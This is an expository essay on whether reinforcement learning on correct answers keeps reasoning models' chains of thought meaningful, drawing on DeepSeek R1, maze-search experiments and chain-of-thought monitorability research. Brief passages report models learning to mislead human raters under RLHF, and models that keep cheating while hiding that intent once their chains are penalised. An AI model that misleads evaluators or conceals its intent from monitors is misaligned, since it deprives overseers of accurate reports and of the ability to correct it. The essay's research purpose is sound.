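Training can remove the pressure to persuade by rewarding correctness instead of approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports a further experiment in which a model was rewarded only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model's explanations were generally so unconvincing that evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure. The training had not rewarded better explanations, whether more persuasive or more accurate.

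## Whether rewarding correct answers keeps the words meaningful

Rewarding a reasoning model for correct answers gives it no incentive to persuade a rater, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the steps before the answer are true or readable.

### Sixteen attempts at one question

DeepSeek describes the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on R1 and R1-Zero, the earlier version that had only reinforcement learning. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 chains of thought with answers. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for marking where the chain began and ended. The training then compared each attempt's reward r with the others:

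Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Attempts with a positive score A become more likely, and attempts with a negative score become less likely.

Suppose the model tries the train question 16 times and gets the right answer, 11:05, four times. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a normalized score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Of the four right attempts, one might add the times correctly, another might copy the colleague's note, a third might make two mistakes that cancel out, and a fourth might switch to Chinese halfway through. All four get the same score, and the training reinforces everything in them.

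Two things can still keep the words meaningful. First, the model starts out writing as people write, and that habit may persist. Second, if the model needs the written 10:40 to get to 11:05, a chain with something useless in its place will more often end in a wrong answer. Rewarding correct answers therefore favors useful steps, whether or not people can read them.

Like RLHF, the training also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, which slows changes in its behavior. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, over a run of 10,400 steps, so small changes could add up.

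### Mixed languages

R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, but its chains were often hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese. The mixing shows that the reward left the model free to change how it wrote. The words may still have kept their meaning, since a bilingual person could follow such a chain.

To make R1's chains of thought more readable, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples written in a conversational style. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in each chain that were in the right language. When DeepSeek later collected chains for further training, it threw out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

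DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the model's chains in one language, whereas without it they mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, the model did about as well at mathematics and slightly worse at programming. Kambhampati and colleagues make the stronger claim that R1's accuracy worsened when DeepSeek retrained it on readable chains. DeepSeek's test supports only a small loss of accuracy, and the finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, a little above R1-Zero, though it had also had other training.

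DeepSeek also judged some of R1's chains directly. In the last stage of training, the reward for safety depended on the chain as well as the final reply, while the reward for helpfulness depended only on the reply. R1's chains are therefore a poor guide to what a reward for correct answers does by itself, and R1-Zero's are a better one.

### Gibberish from a badly run model

A 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, seemed to show that R1's words could lose much more of their meaning. Jose asked R1 each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times and had GPT-4o grade how illegible the chains of thought were. The average illegibility score was 4.3, and some chains were complete gibberish.

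Many companies run copies of R1 because its weights are public, and Jose's requests had gone to Targon's copy. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the same code on Novita's copy. The average score fell to 2.3, and no chain scored above 5. The model also answered more questions correctly. On the questions where Targon's chains had been least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. The most likely explanation is that Targon's copy was faulty. DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so nobody can compare either copy with the developer's own.

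Jose accepted that faulty copies had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that illegible text might still help a model reach an answer, even if legible text would help more. That is possible, but R1's gibberish is no longer good evidence that training on correct answers makes chains unreadable.

### Search records from the wrong maze

A chain can also be readable and have nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch to write such chains. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid.

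For the written steps, the researchers used the record of a standard search method called A*. The method keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes next the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start to that square and h is the number of moves from there to the goal if there were no walls. The record lists every square as the method adds it to the list and again as it finishes with it. A program can check such a record line by line, which nobody can do with pages of ordinary English.

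One group of models trained on 500,000 mazes, each with its own search record and a correct path. A second group trained on the same mazes and paths, but with the records shuffled so that each came from a different maze. On mazes without loops, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, one trained with the matching records solved 79.9%, and one trained with the shuffled records solved 83.3%.

The researchers then trained the models further, rewarding correct paths. The table shows results for two kinds of layout. A record counts as valid only if every step is legal in the search and the steps together lead to the path the model gave.

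| Layout | Records in training | Solved, before and after the reward | Valid records among solved mazes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 80%, then 90% | 97%, then 98% |
| Without loops | From another maze | 83%, then 99.5% | 0% both times |
| With loops | Correct | 56%, then 89% | 81%, then 43% |
| With loops | From another maze | 89%, then 98.5% | 0% both times |

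The chain kept its meaning in the first row. In the third row, however, the reward made the model much better at finding paths while its written searches got worse. A chain that starts out meaningful can therefore lose its meaning under this kind of training, at least by a strict standard under which one illegal step invalidates a record of thousands of tokens.

One possible reason a record of the wrong maze helps is that the extra tokens give the model more room to compute in parallel, as filler tokens do. A comparison with equally long rows of dots would help to test this. A model may also learn something from the wrong records about how squares and walls fit together in general.

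When the researchers swapped only some of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of wrong records approached 100%. They conclude that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one. Alternatively, a model may learn either to rely on the record or to ignore it, and do badly when the mix of records doesn't clearly favor either. Errors in the record also can't mislead a model that ignores it, which might explain why the models with wrong records often did better.

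### From small mazes to large models

The maze experiment, in which a program could check every step, shows that better answers don't prove that the steps before them mean anything. People often infer from a large model's better answers that its steps are meaningful.

The maze result doesn't show that the steps in large models are meaningless. The small models wrote irrelevant records because researchers had trained them to, whereas a large model starts from human writing, where most worked solutions fit their problems. The mazes must also have been solvable without help from the record, but in the cups puzzle, irrelevant text couldn't carry the ball's position from one swap to the next any more than filler could. And when researchers corrupted numbers early in the written reasoning of much larger models, the answers often changed, which wouldn't happen if those models ignored what they had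 written.

Some evidence from larger models supports the other side. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, although they warn that its earlier training makes the result harder to interpret. Kambhampati and colleagues, a team that overlaps with theirs, describe an experiment in which Llama and Qwen models learned to answer questions from examples with correct answers but incorrect steps. These models did better than models that had learned from correct steps. In both cases, though, researchers again supplied the bad steps, so neither experiment shows that a model rewarded for correct answers will come to write irrelevant steps by itself.

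Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that written steps can be useful without having a meaning people can read. They don't rule out such a meaning, but they suspect that where it exists, it may be left over from the training text and not reflect what the model is computing.

The results from the maze models are also a reason not to treat a chain's length as a measure of effort. On mazes like those in training, the model wrote more when the search method needed more steps, but this relationship disappeared on unfamiliar layouts. When the researchers removed the walls, so that almost any route would work, the model solved only 5 of 100 cases and often wrote until it reached its length limit.

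### Whether to call them thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues argue from results like these that nobody should call a model's written steps "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". They worry mainly about misplaced trust. In one experiment they describe, people who had no way to check a model's answers were more likely to accept them, right or wrong, when they also saw its chain of thought or a summary of it. They also think these terms misdirect research, for example towards making chains of thought look more human, which may only make them more persuasive.

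They suggest thinking of the steps as an addition to the prompt. Let T be the task and P some added text. P is a useful addition if

probability of solving T given T and P > probability of solving T given T alone.

Training then teaches the model to write a suitable P for each task, and P doesn't have to make sense to anyone. The irrelevant prompts that raised Qwen's scores on science questions fit the definition of P, but so does a correct proof, so we can't tell from the definition which of the two a particular chain resembles.

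To decide whether to trust an answer, they recommend checking the answer itself instead of reading the steps. This is good advice for a sum or a computer program with reliable tests, but it is less helpful when no one can check the answer, or when the concern is that a model broke a rule to get a correct result.

The argument is stronger against treating a chain of thought as a reason to believe an answer than against using it to predict behaviour. Guan and colleagues' monitors caught more misbehaviour when they could read the chain, and that result holds whether or not the chain counts as thought.

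### A whiteboard and a failing memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, also reject the idea that the chain is an explanation, but give a more definite account of what it is. In their analogy, you are solving a problem on a whiteboard but lose all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would write down whatever you needed next, perhaps in abbreviations only you could read, and wouldn't record every calculation.

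On this account, the chain is a stored state, meaning the information that one step of a computation leaves for the next. Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from all the earlier ones. To get 42, multiply the first five numbers by the same five in reverse order and add up the results:

(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42.

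A machine that writes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 needs the first five numbers to produce the sixth, but someone who saw only the numbers couldn't tell how the machine had calculated them. The machine could also work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second. Or it could use a code, like the fruit names in the cups puzzle, and add 10 to every number it writes.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides some support. The researchers removed everything except numbers and symbols from their models' chains, and performance hardly changed. They also replaced whole numbers with single special tokens that no person could read. Models trained this way multiplied two five-digit numbers better than models trained on ordinary chains, but did worse on another type of problem, where the tokens had to store larger numbers. In these tasks, performance depended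 on the intermediate results and very little on the sentences around them.

The maze experiment doesn't fully fit this account. If the chain stores the state of a computation, a record from the wrong maze should be useless, because it stores nothing about the right one. So Levy's team and Kambhampati's agree that people shouldn't read the chain as an explanation, but they differ on how it helps. Both accounts could be right, for different tasks.

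The whiteboard comparison is also a little too strict, because a later forward pass can use the activations from earlier positions as well as the words there. The written tokens do determine everything the model computes, as Levy and colleagues point out, but the activations can carry unwritten calculations that someone reading the text can't see.

A chain that serves as a state may also be an explanation. In the cups puzzle, the list "5, 5, 4" stores exactly what the model needs for the next swap and shows a reader where the ball was each time. The reader already has the rule that connects the entries, since the prompt lists the swaps. The Catalan numbers seem to explain little because the rule that connects them is the difficult part. How much a stored state explains depends on how much computation happens between one entry and the next, and on whether the model writes its entries in the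 ordinary way.

### Most chains are still readable

So far, models mostly seem to write in the ordinary way. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI calls models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", though it expects that this may not last. Outsiders can't check the company's judgement against the full chains, but it agrees with the new test of R1 and with the high scores Emmons and colleagues reported for several leading models.

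Readable English is probably also useful to the models. A base model has already learned from a lot of text what tends to follow from "so x must be even". It would have to learn a private code during reinforcement learning, and until it could use the code reliably, chains written in it would tend to end in wrong answers, so training would make them less likely. A gradual drift in spelling, grammar or language is more likely than a switch to a private code, because each small change leaves the text usable. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is the sort of change this would predict.

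Developers can reward readability, as DeepSeek did with its language reward, but rewarding or penalising a chain's content is riskier. OpenAI found that training a model's chain not to mention cheating doesn't stop all of the cheating and can teach the model to hide its intent, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had graded some chains by accident and concluded that this was unlikely to have made the models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found this conclusion mostly but not entirely reassuring. Anthropic has reported a similar error that exposed about 8% of chains to the reward, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

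### New reasoning or old

The words may also be more likely to keep their ordinary meaning if the training mostly makes a model use methods it already had. People have probably described those methods, so the usual words will fit. If the training produces new methods, the model may have no existing words for them.

DeepSeek takes the second view of R1-Zero, describing the model as developing new strategies. It reports that words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common during training, and that "wait" was almost absent at first and surged after step 8,000. But a base model can already write "wait, that's wrong", because people do, and such words can become more common without the model learning a new strategy. The surge also came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, at step 8,200. Kambhampati and colleagues add that spreading the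 reward evenly over all the tokens in a chain encourages longer chains even if the reasoning doesn't improve.

The scoring formula is a reason to expect the training to draw out abilities the model already has. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that question, so it can learn only from questions it sometimes gets right. For this reason, Kambhampati and colleagues compare the method to ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts.

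One way to test this is to give the base model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 28% in 16 attempts and more than 99% in 256. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with trained ones over different numbers of attempts. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often solved more of the problems. The training seemed to make good solutions more frequent without making new ones possible. However, the test has a weakness, because a model that tries a problem hundreds of times may sometimes reach the right number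 by luck, with working that makes no sense.

Venhoff and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They adjusted a base model's activations at chosen moments, for instance to make it check its work, and closed much of the accuracy gap between it and a reasoning model on mathematics problems. The base model could evidently already carry out these reasoning steps. But the researchers used a reasoning model to guide when it did so, and knowing when to check a step is a large part of being good at mathematics.

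Other results suggest that the limit isn't fixed. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed however many attempts it had. The scoring formula allows this because the 16 attempts come from the current model, not the base model. Suppose a problem needs three moves and the base model makes each one 1% of the time. It will make all three about once in a million attempts, too rarely for training to find. But if easier problems each reward one of the moves, all three can become common, which can make the combination common too.

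Whether such a combination counts as new reasoning partly depends on the definition, as it does for a proof built from known theorems. It matters more to someone reading the chain that each of the three moves already has a name, so a model that combined them could describe what it was doing in ordinary English, although the reward wouldn't require it to. The harder case would be a shortcut that the model found during training and nobody had written about, such as a way of following the ball without listing where it goes.
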